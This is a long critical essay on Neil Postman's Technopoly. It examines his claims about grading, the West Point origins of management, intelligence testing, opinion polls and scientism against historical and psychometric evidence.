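# Neil Postman on Invisible Technologies and Scientism

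## What Postman means by an invisible technology

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American critic and communications theorist who spent most of his career at New York University. He came to technology from the study of language. In a C-SPAN interview, *Technopoly* (1992), he said that he started out as an English teacher, did graduate work at Columbia, largely in linguistics, and took a first job teaching linguistics at San Francisco State College. For ten years he edited *Et Cetera*, the journal of General Semantics, a movement that studies how words mislead the people who use them. His best-known earlier book, *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), was almost entirely about television. He told the interviewer he had since decided that no single medium could explain American culture and that one had to look at a whole system of techniques and technologies.

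In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) sorts cultures into three types. In a tool-using culture, religion or custom decides what tools are for. In a technocracy, such as nineteenth-century America, tools compete with tradition but both survive. In a Technopoly, people look to technology for their authority, their satisfactions and their orders, and the older alternatives become, in his phrase, "invisible and therefore irrelevant". He thought the United States was the only Technopoly so far. Much of the book concerns obvious technologies such as clocks, stethoscopes and computers. Chapter 8, "Invisible Technologies", extends the argument to things few people would call technology, such as exam grades, opinion polls, college courses and the management of a firm. Chapter 9, "Scientism", turns to social science.

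Postman opens chapter 8 by defining an ideology as a set of assumptions "of which we are barely conscious" but which still directs how we give the world shape and order. Language is his purest example, because grammar determines what can have a name, and what counts as a thing or a process, before anyone speaks. Near the end of the chapter, he defines a technique as a system of "procedures and rules designed to standardize behavior". An invisible technology is a technique that works like a machine and carries an ideology as a machine does, but that its users do not think of as technology. On C-SPAN he used the term more loosely for any "systematic and repeatable technique" that tends to constrain people's thinking, and he named statistics, polling and bureaucratic forms as examples.

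### From questions to courses

Postman begins with the form of a question. He asks the reader to fill in the year of Thomas Jefferson's death, then asks again with four choices: 1788, 1826, 1926 and 1809. Anyone who knows the answer is 1826 will do equally well both ways. Someone who knows only roughly when Jefferson lived will almost certainly get the fill-in version wrong. With four choices, that person can rule out 1926 and has a one in three chance, or one in two if they also remember that he was president after 1800. The same knowledge can therefore produce different results depending on how the question is asked. Postman takes this to show that the structure of a question is no more neutral than its content. This differs from the familiar complaint that a test favors people from a certain background.

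His other two examples are more or less jokes. In the first, two priests write to the Pope. One asks whether he may smoke while praying and is told no, since prayer deserves full attention. The other asks whether he may pray while smoking and is told yes, since it is always right to pray. The second example, which Postman doubts is true, is set in a Lithuanian village where a disease leaves its victims in a deathlike coma, and people fear they have been burying the living. One party proposes putting food, water and an air vent in each coffin. Another proposes fixing a twelve-inch stake inside the lid, over the heart. Postman explains that the first party asked how to make sure nobody was buried alive, while the second asked how to make sure everyone they buried was dead.

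Postman's coffin story is less precise than he makes it seem. His two questions describe the same outcome, since nobody is buried alive exactly when everyone buried is dead. The food and the air vent also don't answer the question he assigns to them, because they help the victim survive a live burial rather than prevent one. The two parties differ mainly in what they care about, and the wording of their questions follows from that. The story therefore illustrates a weaker point than the Jefferson example does, where the asker's purpose stays fixed and only the format changes.

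Postman then moves from questions to symbols, using zero as his example. Zero reached Europe from India in the tenth century and had taken hold by the thirteenth. He asks the reader to multiply MMMMMM by MMDCXXVI. This is nearly impossible in Roman numerals, and medieval people doing arithmetic used an abacus instead. In the Hindu notation the problem is 6,000 times 2,626, and a child can solve it by multiplying 2,626 by six to get 15,756 and adding three zeros. The abacists objected to a sign for nothing, and Postman says he would probably have sided with them. Zero matters to him because it lets people easily think certain thoughts that were once out of reach for most of them, and because the arithmetic built on it eventually led to statistics, and so to the intelligence tests and opinion polls he attacks in the middle of the chapter.

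Postman's example of the college course adds the element of disguise. He had taught about two hundred courses and could not say why each lasted exactly fifteen weeks, or why each meeting lasted an hour and fifty minutes. If the reason is administrative convenience, he writes, then the course is a "fraudulent technology", because colleges present it as a good structure for learning when it is really a structure for allocating rooms, keeping records and controlling faculty time. But he never shows that convenience is the reason, or that fifteen weeks is worse for learning than ten or thirty. His testimony that he worked within this arrangement for thirty years without knowing where it came from is most of the evidence he needs for the claim about invisibility, but it is not enough for the charge of fraud.

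In the last step, nobody can picture doing without the technique, and Postman says it has become "autonomous". Students and teachers come to think that education would be impossible without courses, and politicians that they would be adrift without polls. People no longer know whether the method or the institution came first, so they find it hard to change either. Postman accepts that techniques bring clarity and efficiency, that no one can reasonably object to using them for human purposes, and that management may well be the best way for a modern business to run its affairs. He objects to "the triumph of technique", the stage at which one method has become sacred and ruled out the others.

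### Grades, West Point and the invention of management

Postman's main historical example links grading to management. He writes that in 1792 William Farish, a tutor at Cambridge, suggested giving students' papers a quantitative mark. Schools on the Continent adopted the practice, including the École Polytechnique in Paris, which Postman later treats as the birthplace of social science. Sylvanus Thayer, who took over the United States Military Academy at West Point in 1817, borrowed numerical marks from Paris and added a line-and-staff system of his own. He split the academy into two divisions, each a hierarchy, and ran it in writing and seldom in person, requiring daily, weekly and monthly reports that passed up each line to a central staff office.

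Two cadets of the class of 1819 carried the method into industry. In 1832 Daniel Tyler did a time-and-motion study at the Springfield Armory, the federal arms factory in Massachusetts, and set production norms for every job there. In 1839 George Whistler organized the Western Railroad in tiers, with a central office over regional managers, who were over local ones. Other American firms copied them. Following the accounting historians Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve, Postman argues that "management invented modern business", whereas most people suppose that businesses devised management because the Industrial Revolution demanded it. If he is right, management is a clear example of an invisible technology, because people now take a school's way of controlling cadets for the natural way to run a company.

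Postman has little evidence about Farish. He cites one article, which Hoskin published in 1979, and admits that hardly anything else is known of the man. His endnote adds an anecdote about a movable partition wall in Farish's house. The wider change is better documented. Musgrave describes how, by the early 1800s, Cambridge was ranking its students precisely by their marks on written exams, which had won favor partly because they could handle algebra and fine definitions better than oral ones. That motive is more modest than a wish to quantify human thought, and it would have existed with or without Farish. Postman also doesn't explain how the practice got from Cambridge to a Paris school founded in 1794, a year after Britain and France had gone to war.

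Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, noted in his diary in 1785 that he had examined 58 students and sorted them into four classes: twenty *optimi*, sixteen second *optimi*, twelve *inferiores* and ten *pejores*. This was 32 years before Thayer and seven before Farish. Stiles's classes showed that a student in one class had done better than a student in the next, but not by how much, and they gave him nothing to add up. Numerical marks can be summed over subjects and weeks, averaged, and turned into a single running position for each person. Postman claims only that Thayer's *numerical* marks were "probably" the first in America, so Stiles's classes don't refute him. They do show that Americans were sorting students by performance before 1817. Thayer himself had left Dartmouth in 1807 at the top of his class, according to HistoryNet, so someone there was already ranking graduates.

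West Point had examined cadets before Thayer. *Documents about the USMA Department of Mathematical Sciences* lists a statement of the examination of cadets in arithmetic, algebra and geometry from 1806. The practice had probably lapsed by 1817, when, according to American Heritage's *Mutiny At West Point*, examinations were unknown and favoritism decided who graduated. Thayer's thoroughness with marks does seem to have been new. According to another American Heritage article, he kept up-to-date abstracts of every cadet's debts, demerits and grades, and when a cadet came to ask for an advance to buy a coat, Thayer would glance into his desk and tell him that he already owed thirty-five dollars and forty-two cents.

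Postman concludes from this that if a number can be given to the quality of a thought, one can also be given to mercy, love, beauty or sanity. This does not follow, because a mathematics examiner awards points for correct steps, and no one has an agreed list of correct steps for mercy. He may still be right that people who grow up with marks accept other numbers more easily, but that is a claim about habit, and he offers no test of it. It is also doubtful that calling one man's essay an A and another's a C+ would have sounded like gibberish to Jefferson, as Postman claims. By Postman's own dates, Jefferson was alive in the time of both Farish and Thayer, and he had signed the law that founded West Point.

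### The quarrel over Springfield

Postman's version departs most plainly from his sources in the Springfield episode. He writes that Tyler's methods brought a dramatic rise in productivity and a fall in costs, but these gains came almost a decade after the 1832 study, not soon after it as a reader would naturally suppose. Hoskin and Macve (2000), in *Knowing More as Knowing Less*, date the use of Tyler's approach from 1841, and Hoskin and Macve (1994), in *Reappraising the Genesis of Managerialism*, put the economic breakthrough in 1841–42. Their 1988 article, which Postman cites, had already placed the change after 1840. Tyson (1990), in *Accounting for Labor in the Early 19th Century*, reports that in the years between, under a civilian superintendent, John Robb, management relaxed, discipline slipped and the armory's labor and capital costs rose sharply.

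Thomas Tyson, also an accounting historian, has been the most persistent critic of the West Point story, and he explains the delay in economic terms. Skilled gunsmiths were scarce in the 1820s and would not have accepted set quotas. The armory had a guaranteed market, and Congress fixed its output. Public and private arms makers freely shared their cost figures and labor policies, so none of them needed elaborate accounts to hold wages down. The panic of 1837 and a depression then left workers with little power to resist. The government moved from renewable contracts to open purchases, stronger competitors entered the trade, and machines replaced much of the skill. On this view, the armory adopted a stricter system when the labor market allowed it and competition made it necessary, and the superintendent's schooling mattered little.

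Hoskin and Macve reply that the changes of 1842 came from West Point graduates in the Ordnance Department, the army office that oversaw the armory, and not from outside economic pressure. Roswell Lee, who ran Springfield from 1815 to 1833, dominated the industry in the 1820s and could have brought in any system he liked. He did not, so they think an idea was missing. They also point to Britain, where the engineering firm of Boulton & Watt and the ironworks at Dowlais were under plenty of economic pressure and kept very sophisticated accounts of materials, machines and costs, but never built lasting standards of human performance into them. Unlike Springfield and the American railroads, these firms lacked men who had spent their youth writing, being examined and receiving marks.

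Some of the evidence favors Tyson. A Major Dalliba inspected Springfield in 1819, the year Tyler graduated, and found monthly accounts with each workman's name, the rate for each task, and the type and quality of his work. All but 52 of the 244 men earned piece rates, which Lee had set by "much experiment" so that a good worker could make $1.40 a day. So the armory was recording and pricing individual work before any graduate of Thayer's system could have taught it how. That is still some way short of requiring a set output from each man. Hoskin and Macve write that Tyler worked out the time each task "ought" to take, but Tyson (2000), in *Accounting History and the Emperor's New Clothes*, objects that Tyler's own account has "could". The verb matters because Postman's version requires a norm for how long a job ought to take, and the time in which it could be done is only a measurement.

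Tyson's best point is about imitation. Arms makers constantly visited and hired from one another, so if norms had produced such gains at Springfield, other factories should have copied them. He finds no such accounting anywhere in the United States before the early 1900s. Even the Waltham Watch Company, which had managers trained at West Point, 2,400 workers by 1885 and detailed records of individual labor costs, shows no sign of it. But he goes too far when he says that the word "accountability" appears in no document before 1890. His own 1990 article quotes Dalliba's 1819 report, which says that "complete accountability" prevailed at Springfield. In *Keeping the Record Straight*, Tyson (1993) accused his opponents of selecting facts to suit a theory, but by 2000 he accepted that West Point training had improved discipline, and with it productivity, at both Springfield and Waltham.

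Postman's argument still has some support after that concession. Men from one military school did help to bring tighter control to an armory and a railroad, and they had lived under such control as students. This casts doubt on the assumption that business must have invented its own methods, but it is far from showing that business needs played no part, which is what "management invented modern business" requires. His statement that British industry knew nothing of management as late as 1830 is weaker. He names the historian Sidney Pollard among his authorities, and Hoskin and Macve now accept that newer archival work has helped to refute Pollard's view that British firms did not use accounts to manage. Postman's statement can be true only if "management" means just the measurement of individual human performance. He had a better-documented case in his own third chapter, where he traces the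 belief that a system can do people's thinking for them to Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* of 1911. Even Tyson would accept that norms of human output existed by then.

### Is everything a technology, and do technologies act?

Postman's list of invisible technologies is very long and includes, besides the cases above, credit cards, accounting procedures and achievement tests. A reader may fairly wonder what it leaves out, since a recipe and a marriage service also follow rules that few people think about. English and zero also don't fit his own definition of technique, because nobody designed English to standardize behavior, and zero is a sign, not a set of rules. Postman partly admits this when he says that zero may not exactly have an ideology but does contain an idea.

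The best defense of Postman's definition is that language and zero are only introductory examples. The chapter's main argument rests on grades, courses, polls and management, each of which has designers, written rules and possible substitutes. If the definition is limited to procedures of that kind, it excludes a good deal, and one can ask of each case whether its users mistake its purpose. The drawback is that the claim that language is "pure ideology" becomes a separate thesis that the rest of the chapter doesn't need. The defense also shows that Postman never makes clear *to whom* a technique is invisible, since the registrar who draws up the timetable knows exactly why a class lasts an hour and fifty minutes.

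The other objection is the charge of technological determinism, the view that machines shape society whatever people decide. Postman invites this charge in his first chapter when he says of any technology that "its functions follow from its form", and that once a culture admits it, "it plays out its hand". In chapter 8 he describes a technique becoming autonomous, like a robot that no longer obeys its master. But people award grades, and his own history is full of people making choices. Charles V of France helped move the mechanical clock from the monastery to the marketplace when he ordered the citizens of Paris in 1370 to live by the bells of the royal palace. Springfield is even harder to reconcile with the idea of an autonomous technique, because Tyler's study went unused for about nine years under a superintendent who did not care to use it, and took effect only when army officers with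 the power to impose it decided to do so.

Postman can answer that the robot is a figure of speech for how people stop seeing alternatives and then behave as though the technique had given an order. Several passages support this reading. He says that uses are "largely" determined by structure, not wholly, and he allows that a culture may refuse to admit a technology. He ends the chapter by urging readers to make their techniques visible "so that they may be restored to our sovereignty", which would be pointless advice from a determinist. This is the more defensible version of his view and probably the one he held, whatever his metaphors suggest.

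Postman's account still leaves out a more ordinary reason why techniques last. A professor may know that fifteen weeks is arbitrary but be unable to change it, because the rooms, the other courses and the students' degree requirements all run on the same calendar. Even if everyone preferred another arrangement, each might be unable to switch alone. Postman's remedy, to learn where a technique came from and what it is good for, helps people who have forgotten that there was ever a choice. It doesn't solve the problem for the professor, who already knows there are alternatives and needs the rest of the university to change at the same time.

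## Intelligence tests and opinion polls

Postman's longest example of an invisible technology is statistics. He accepts its use in physics and some social statistics, such as the share of young black men who have spent time in prison, because a figure like that can point to a cause and suggest what to do. He asks how far people have let statistics into places "where it does not belong". He gives examples instead of a rule for finding those places. The worst offender, in his view, is Francis Galton (1822–1911), the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" and thought he could measure anything.

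Galton made a "beauty map" of the British Isles by classifying the girls he passed as attractive, indifferent or repellent. London ranked highest and Aberdeen lowest. He also measured boredom by counting fidgets and proposed a statistical inquiry into whether prayer works. Postman treats all of this as the same folly, but the prayer study is better than the map. The map records Galton's taste, and counting more girls would not turn it into a fact about Aberdeen. Whether prayer lengthens life, however, can be tested against how long people live. Galton pointed out in 1872 that whole nations prayed for their sovereigns, and he found that sovereigns died younger than other well-off people. The comparison is crude, because other things about being a sovereign may shorten life, but it measures the right thing. Postman doesn't give a rule for when to use statistics, but these cases suggest that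 it is appropriate where people can agree beforehand on what to count.

Intelligence is a hard case under that rule. Postman writes that at an exhibition in 1884 Galton charged visitors threepence to measure their skulls and gave them his assessment of their intelligence. Galton's own list of the measurements includes eyesight, hearing, reaction time, breathing power, strength, height and weight, but does not mention skulls. He did hope that people with sharper senses would prove more intelligent. In 1901 Clark Wissler, at Columbia, found that measurements of this kind had almost no connection with students' grades, and psychologists moved on to tests like those of Alfred Binet, who set children problems similar to their schoolwork. Psychologists were more self-critical than Postman allows, since they gave up the earlier measurements because they predicted almost nothing.

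### Three points from Gould

Postman takes his case against intelligence tests from the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose *The Mismeasure of Man* appeared in 1981. Gould first warns against reification, the mistake of turning an abstract word into a thing. "Intelligence" is a word for various abilities that people approve of, but anyone who imagines it as an organ, like the liver, will expect science to find and measure it. Gould also argues that ranking people in a single series requires a single criterion, for which a number seems ideal, and that once the number exists, people forget that somebody chose the definition behind it. Postman compares this to ranking women's beauty by breast size, which would "objectively" prove Dolly Parton more beautiful than Audrey Hepburn.

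A single ranking hides a decision about how much each ability should count. Suppose Ann scores 130 on one ability and 90 on another, while Ben scores 100 and 115. If the two abilities count equally, Ann averages 110 and Ben 107.5. If the first counts for 40 percent and the second for 60, Ben has 109 and Ann 106. Ann leads whenever the first ability gets more than about 45 percent of the weight. The right weights can't be settled from the scores alone, so someone has to decide which ability matters more, and for what purpose.

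### What the scores predict

Psychometricians, the psychologists who design and study these tests, can reply that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a fact Postman leaves out. This makes cases like Ann and Ben less common. If scores follow a bell curve and two abilities have a correlation of *r*, the chance that two people picked at random come in the same order on both is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This chance rises from one half with no correlation to two thirds with a correlation of .5, where the choice of weights can change the order of only one pair in three.

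Gould knew about these correlations and thought psychologists had misread them. He criticized factor analysis, which replaces a large table of correlations with a few underlying dimensions, or factors. Charles Spearman, who introduced the method in 1904, found one factor common to all his tests and called it *g*. Gould objected that *g* depends on where the analyst draws the axes. If each test is drawn as an arrow, the arrows spread out like a fan, and an axis through the middle gives a general factor. If the analyst instead runs one axis through the verbal tests and another through the spatial tests, the general factor disappears, though the new axes account for the data equally well.

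Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, replied that the axes through such clusters are often correlated, so the general factor reappears one level up. He estimated that it typically accounts for about half of what a test has in common with other tests, whereas Gould had called it a small percentage. On reification, Carroll agreed with Gould that a factor is not a physical thing. He thought of *g* as a useful abstraction, like gravity or mass in physics. This is a fair account of Carroll's own practice, but Spearman did describe *g* as a kind of mental energy, so Gould had not invented the error.

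Carroll also thought that Gould had confused measuring people with judging their worth. A scale of ability ranks people as a scale of height does, without implying that those who rank higher are better people. He pointed to methods that grade test items by difficulty and place each person at the level where they start to fail. These methods resolve the ranking objection for a single ability, but they don't determine how to combine several. Carroll warned that a *g* taken from mostly verbal tests may be weighted toward verbal ability. So whoever picks the tests also chooses, knowingly or not, how much each ability counts in comparing Ann and Ben.

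Psychometricians can also say that a score may predict something even if it doesn't measure any particular thing in the head. Postman quotes the psychologist E. L. Thorndike's admission that nobody knew just what intelligence tests measured, and concludes that testers "quite literally do not know what they are doing". But people used thermometers for some two centuries before they had a good theory of heat. In 1996 Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, a task force of the American Psychological Association, reviewed the evidence in *Intelligence*. They reported a correlation of about .50 between test scores and school grades, so scores account for about a quarter of the variation in grades. They also noted that two dozen theorists, asked to define intelligence, had recently given two dozen somewhat different definitions, so the tests predicted grades without an agreed definition of intelligence.

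Later figures for school are about as high. Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, cite an analysis of 240 studies that found a correlation of .54 with grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of scores. They also cite a correlation of .81 between general ability at age 11 and educational attainment at 16. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* cites a more recent analysis that found a correlation of about .44 with grades. The figure for college is lower. Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2025), in *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, found a correlation of .32 among 1960s students, but all of them had earned degrees, so the weakest students had already dropped out.

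Estimates of how well intelligence tests predict job performance have fallen sharply. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation with general mental ability at .51, a figure that became standard in the field. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut it to .31 in 2022 and explained why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hire. If they hire the high scorers, employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, which weakens the correlation. Researchers correct for this. If applicants' scores spread one and a half times as widely as employees' scores, the usual formula raises an observed correlation of .25 to .36. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, most of whom had not been hired on that test, so hiring had hardly narrowed the range of their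 scores. Earlier researchers had given these studies the large correction that suited the other 20 percent.

The new figure may still be too high or too low. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) uses only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples, and arrives at .22. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that employers have long valued mental ability and may well have selected for it, and that Sackett and colleagues did not account for job complexity. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, agree that the old estimates were inflated but attribute this to the use of national norms instead of the actual pool of applicants. By the formula above, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker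 67 percent of the time if the correlation is .51, 60 percent if it is .31, and 57 percent if it is .22. This is better than a coin toss, but not by a large margin. Sackett and colleagues estimate the correlation for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, at .42.

An employer who wants a diverse workforce needs to know how much the average scores of racial groups differ on each hiring method. In these tables, Sackett and colleagues list the average gap between white and black test-takers beside each method's validity. The gap is .79 standard deviations for ability tests and .23 for structured interviews. Postman saw no use in comparing racial groups' average scores and decided that the only plausible motive was to give prejudice a scientific cover. He is right, though, that a teacher or an employer can learn nothing certain about a particular person from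 the averages.

### Correlation without a common cause

Even if every test correlates with every other, it doesn't follow that the correlations have a single mental cause. Neisser and colleagues made this point in 1996, and ten years later van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed in detail, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, how the correlations could arise without one. In their opening example, an ecologist surveys several lakes and finds that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants. A factor analysis would then produce a "general factor" of lake quality. Yet no single substance need be responsible, because clean water, plants and fish can each help the others thrive.

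In their model, which they call mutualism, mental processes such as memory and reasoning start out undeveloped and uncorrelated. Each process *x*ᵢ grows according to the equation

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other processes. The first term gives ordinary growth that levels off at a ceiling *K*ᵢ, which depends on a person's biological resources. The second adds the help that the process gets from the others, with *M*ᵢⱼ as the strength of that help. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. Once growth stops, each process stands at *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, its own ceiling plus what the others contribute. Take two processes that help each other with equal strength *m*, and suppose that their ceilings vary equally from person to person but have no correlation.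 The processes themselves will then have a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is about .38 when *m* is .2. The same mechanism, spread over many processes, makes all the tests correlate.

The model shows that the correlations alone can't prove that *g* has a single cause, though it doesn't rule one out. So Gould's warning about reification stands. It applies to anyone who infers from "these scores go together" that "this person has a lot of intelligence in them", but not to an admissions officer who uses a score only as a forecast. The objection to ranking still holds for people with uneven abilities, like Ann and Ben, but it weakens as the correlations get stronger.

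Gould's point about the hidden definition holds up best, and the job figures illustrate it better than anything in *Technopoly*. For more than twenty years psychologists repeated .51 as a fact, and few readers could have known that it rested on an assumption about who had applied for the jobs. Sackett and colleagues write that the problem had been "hiding in plain sight". A reviewer asked them why they hadn't published 40 years earlier and saved the field a lot of trouble. But psychometricians found the mistake, using statistics, and Postman's picture of a culture that ignores such criticism leaves them out.

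### Four objections to polls

In the spring of 1990 Postman attended a retreat where 23 Democratic congressmen spent two days discussing how to make America's future more survivable and humane. Eight of the ten consultants were pollsters. They reported that the public had lost interest in the women's movement and did not think the drug problem was getting worse. As Postman saw it, the congressmen set aside their own ideas in favor of these trends. He accepts that a poll can be reliable on a narrow question, such as how someone plans to vote. But he objects to using polls to guide policy because the answers depend on the wording, an opinion is not a thing inside a person that a pollster can extract, respondents may know nothing about the subject, and polls let leaders hand their responsibility to the voters.

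Experiments support the objection about wording, which Postman backs only with invented examples and his joke about smoking and praying. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Tom Smith compared two versions of a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. In the mid-1980s, 20 to 25 percent of people said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65 percent said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Donald Rugg reported an older case in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). When interviewers asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62 percent said no, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should forbid them.

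These people may still have had settled opinions. In 2013 Gregory Huber and Celia Paris found that Americans don't think "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" cover the same programs, so someone could sincerely want less of one and more of the other. "Forbid" and "not allow" do mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Bregje Holleman argued in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) that both versions measure the same attitude, and that people with mild views tend to answer no to either version. If so, the wording affects people's answers more than their opinions. This still matters a great deal to a congressman who sees only the percentage, but Postman goes too far when he says that opinion on almost any issue is "a function of the question asked".

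Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public's judgment in *The Rational Public*, which came out in the same year as *Technopoly*. They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once in identical words over about fifty years. Collective opinion had not changed significantly on 58 percent of them, and where it had, the shift was usually modest and made sense as a response to events. Page and Shapiro accepted that many individuals know little and answer erratically, but argued that random errors cancel out in a large sample. If 400 people in a sample of 1,000 know the subject and favor a policy by 240 to 160, and the other 600 guess and split evenly, the policy still wins by 540 to 460.

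The argument fails when the uninformed lean the same way. If the 600 share a false belief and oppose the policy by 360 to 240, it loses by 520 to 480. The result may also be stable from year to year, because the false belief is stable too. Foreign aid is a real example. In surveys during the 2010s, the Kaiser Family Foundation found that Americans on average thought aid took up more than a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1 percent. When interviewers told people the true figure, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell by about half. Postman had imagined a poll on aid to Nicaragua that printed people's beliefs next to what they didn't know, and he thought pollsters would never want to publish one. The foundation's surveys came close to doing this. George Gallup had proposed in 1947 that interviewers first find out what people knew about an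 issue, then let them answer in their own words, and only then ask for a yes or no.

### Opinions and "opinioning"

Postman's most interesting objection to polls is that people engage in "opinioning", a process of learning, questioning and debate, rather than simply having opinions. He argues that a poll interrupts this process and then conceals it. Two sociologists had already attacked polls on similar grounds, though neither is in his bibliography. Herbert Blumer argued in 1948 that public opinion forms through groups with unequal influence, and that pollsters who add up individual answers are measuring something else. Pierre Bourdieu, in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), denied that everyone has an opinion on everything, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

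There is good evidence that interviewers can produce the opinions they record. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they questioned in Cincinnati gave a view on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), explained such results by supposing that most people hold a mixture of considerations, often conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind first. This is close to Postman's view, but the considerations Zaller describes are fairly durable, and he used survey data to study them, so we can learn something about opinioning from a poll.

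The political scientist James Fishkin designed a kind of poll meant to let the process happen. He surveys a random sample of the public, brings the people together for a few days with balanced briefing papers, small-group discussions and experts to question, and then surveys them again. At the first of these deliberative polls, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters near Dallas. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent.

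Changes of that size make it unlikely that the first survey had extracted a finished opinion. Deliberative polls also address the complaint about ignorance, because people learn about a subject before they give their final answer. But a politician can't use them to find out what the country thinks, because the rest of the country did not take part. The organizers also choose the briefing papers and the experts, which can influence the answers as the form of a question does, but on a larger scale.

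In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could answer surveys in place of people. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had the model answer the General Social Survey as each of them. The model matched the participants' answers about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Both defenders and critics of polling can cite this second result, because most answers were steady enough to suggest that the survey had measured something real, but nearly one in five had changed within two weeks.

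Evidence from 2025 is less favorable to the simulations. Tianyi Peng and colleagues, in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, built models of individuals from their answers to hundreds of questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between person and model was only about .2. Jamie Cummins tried 252 ways of setting up simulated respondents and found that the results depended heavily on the setup, much as poll results depend on the wording of the questions. Sean Westwood showed that an automated respondent could pass 99.8 percent of the checks that online pollsters use to catch careless or fake participants, so a plausible set of answers no longer shows that anyone holds those opinions. Newer models may imitate individuals better, and may even simulate a weekend of argument, but testing their prediction of the outcome would still require bringing the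 people together.

Postman's complaint about responsibility concerns politicians more than polls, and he extends it to television writers who work for the ratings. His evidence is the retreat, where he saw congressmen listen to pollsters, but he did not follow how they later voted. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro found that the Clinton White House had used polls on health care mainly to choose the words to sell a plan it had already settled on. That may be no more admirable than following the trends, but it is a different fault, because the leader still makes the decision.

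Postman also assumes that representatives would judge better if they relied on their own experience, but they often misjudge what their constituents want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared American state politicians' guesses about their districts' views with the districts' real views. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and on some issues Republicans were off by more than 20 percentage points. Representatives may have good reason to overrule the voters, but without a poll they may not know they are doing it.

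## Scientism and the status of social science

Postman moves from polls and intelligence tests to the disciplines that supply them. He opens chapter 9 with reports by Daniel Goleman, who covered social science for The New York Times. Goleman had written that people fear death, that Asian-American students do well because they come from intact families that value advanced degrees, and that socially inept children tend to be unpopular. Postman finds it comic that anyone calls these discoveries. He thinks psychologists and sociologists want the authority of physics, and that the public is eager to grant it.

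He calls this Scientism and first defines it as three connected ideas: that researchers can study human behavior by the methods of the natural sciences, that social science yields principles for organizing society rationally and humanely, and that faith in science can give life meaning, morality and even a sense of immortality. Near the end of the chapter he defines it more strongly, as the "illusory belief" that a standardized set of procedures called science can provide an unimpeachable source of moral authority. A psychologist could hold the first idea and reject this belief, since an experiment on memory implies nothing about right and wrong. Postman therefore needs separate arguments about whether social research is science and whether any science can settle moral questions.

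### Hayek and the engineers of Paris

Postman took much of this from *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek used "scientism" to mean the "slavish imitation of the method and language of Science". Hayek traced both scientism and modern socialism to the engineers of the École Polytechnique, the Paris school that, in Postman's account, also adopted numerical marks. In 1814 Pierre-Simon de Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Henri de Saint-Simon, Prosper Enfantin and Auguste Comte hoped for similar knowledge of society. Comte, a former student of the school, gave sociology its name and later founded a Religion of Humanity with its own priests and calendar, so the idea of science as a faith predates Postman. Postman mistakenly lists Lavoisier among the school's teachers, but Lavoisier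 was guillotined in May 1794, months before classes began.

A more serious problem is that Postman uses Hayek's criticism of bad social science against nearly all social science. He quotes Hayek as saying that social science "has contributed scarcely anything to our understanding of social phenomena". In the original sentence, Hayek says this of the ambition to imitate science "in its methods rather than its spirit". Hayek was a social scientist, and he believed that economics had made progress when it used methods suited to its subject. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he blamed recent economic policy on scientism, because governments had trusted a simple correlation between employment and total demand.

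Hayek may also have been unfair to Comte. *Fallait-il oublier Comte ?* argues that Hayek's case against him is largely circular, and that Hayek overlooked how central spontaneous order, one of his own favorite ideas, was to Comte's account of society.

### Winks, planets and housepainters

Postman's argument that social research is not science starts from a distinction between processes and practices, which he credits to the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Processes, such as the melting of ice, follow natural laws. Practices, such as forming a government or falling in love, come from human decisions and have meanings. A blink is a process with physiological causes, but a wink is a practice, and Postman thinks it "quite impossible to explain or predict in terms of causal relations". The example comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous in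 1973, though Postman mentions neither. Geertz concluded that anthropology was an *interpretive* science, whereas Postman concludes that it is not a science.

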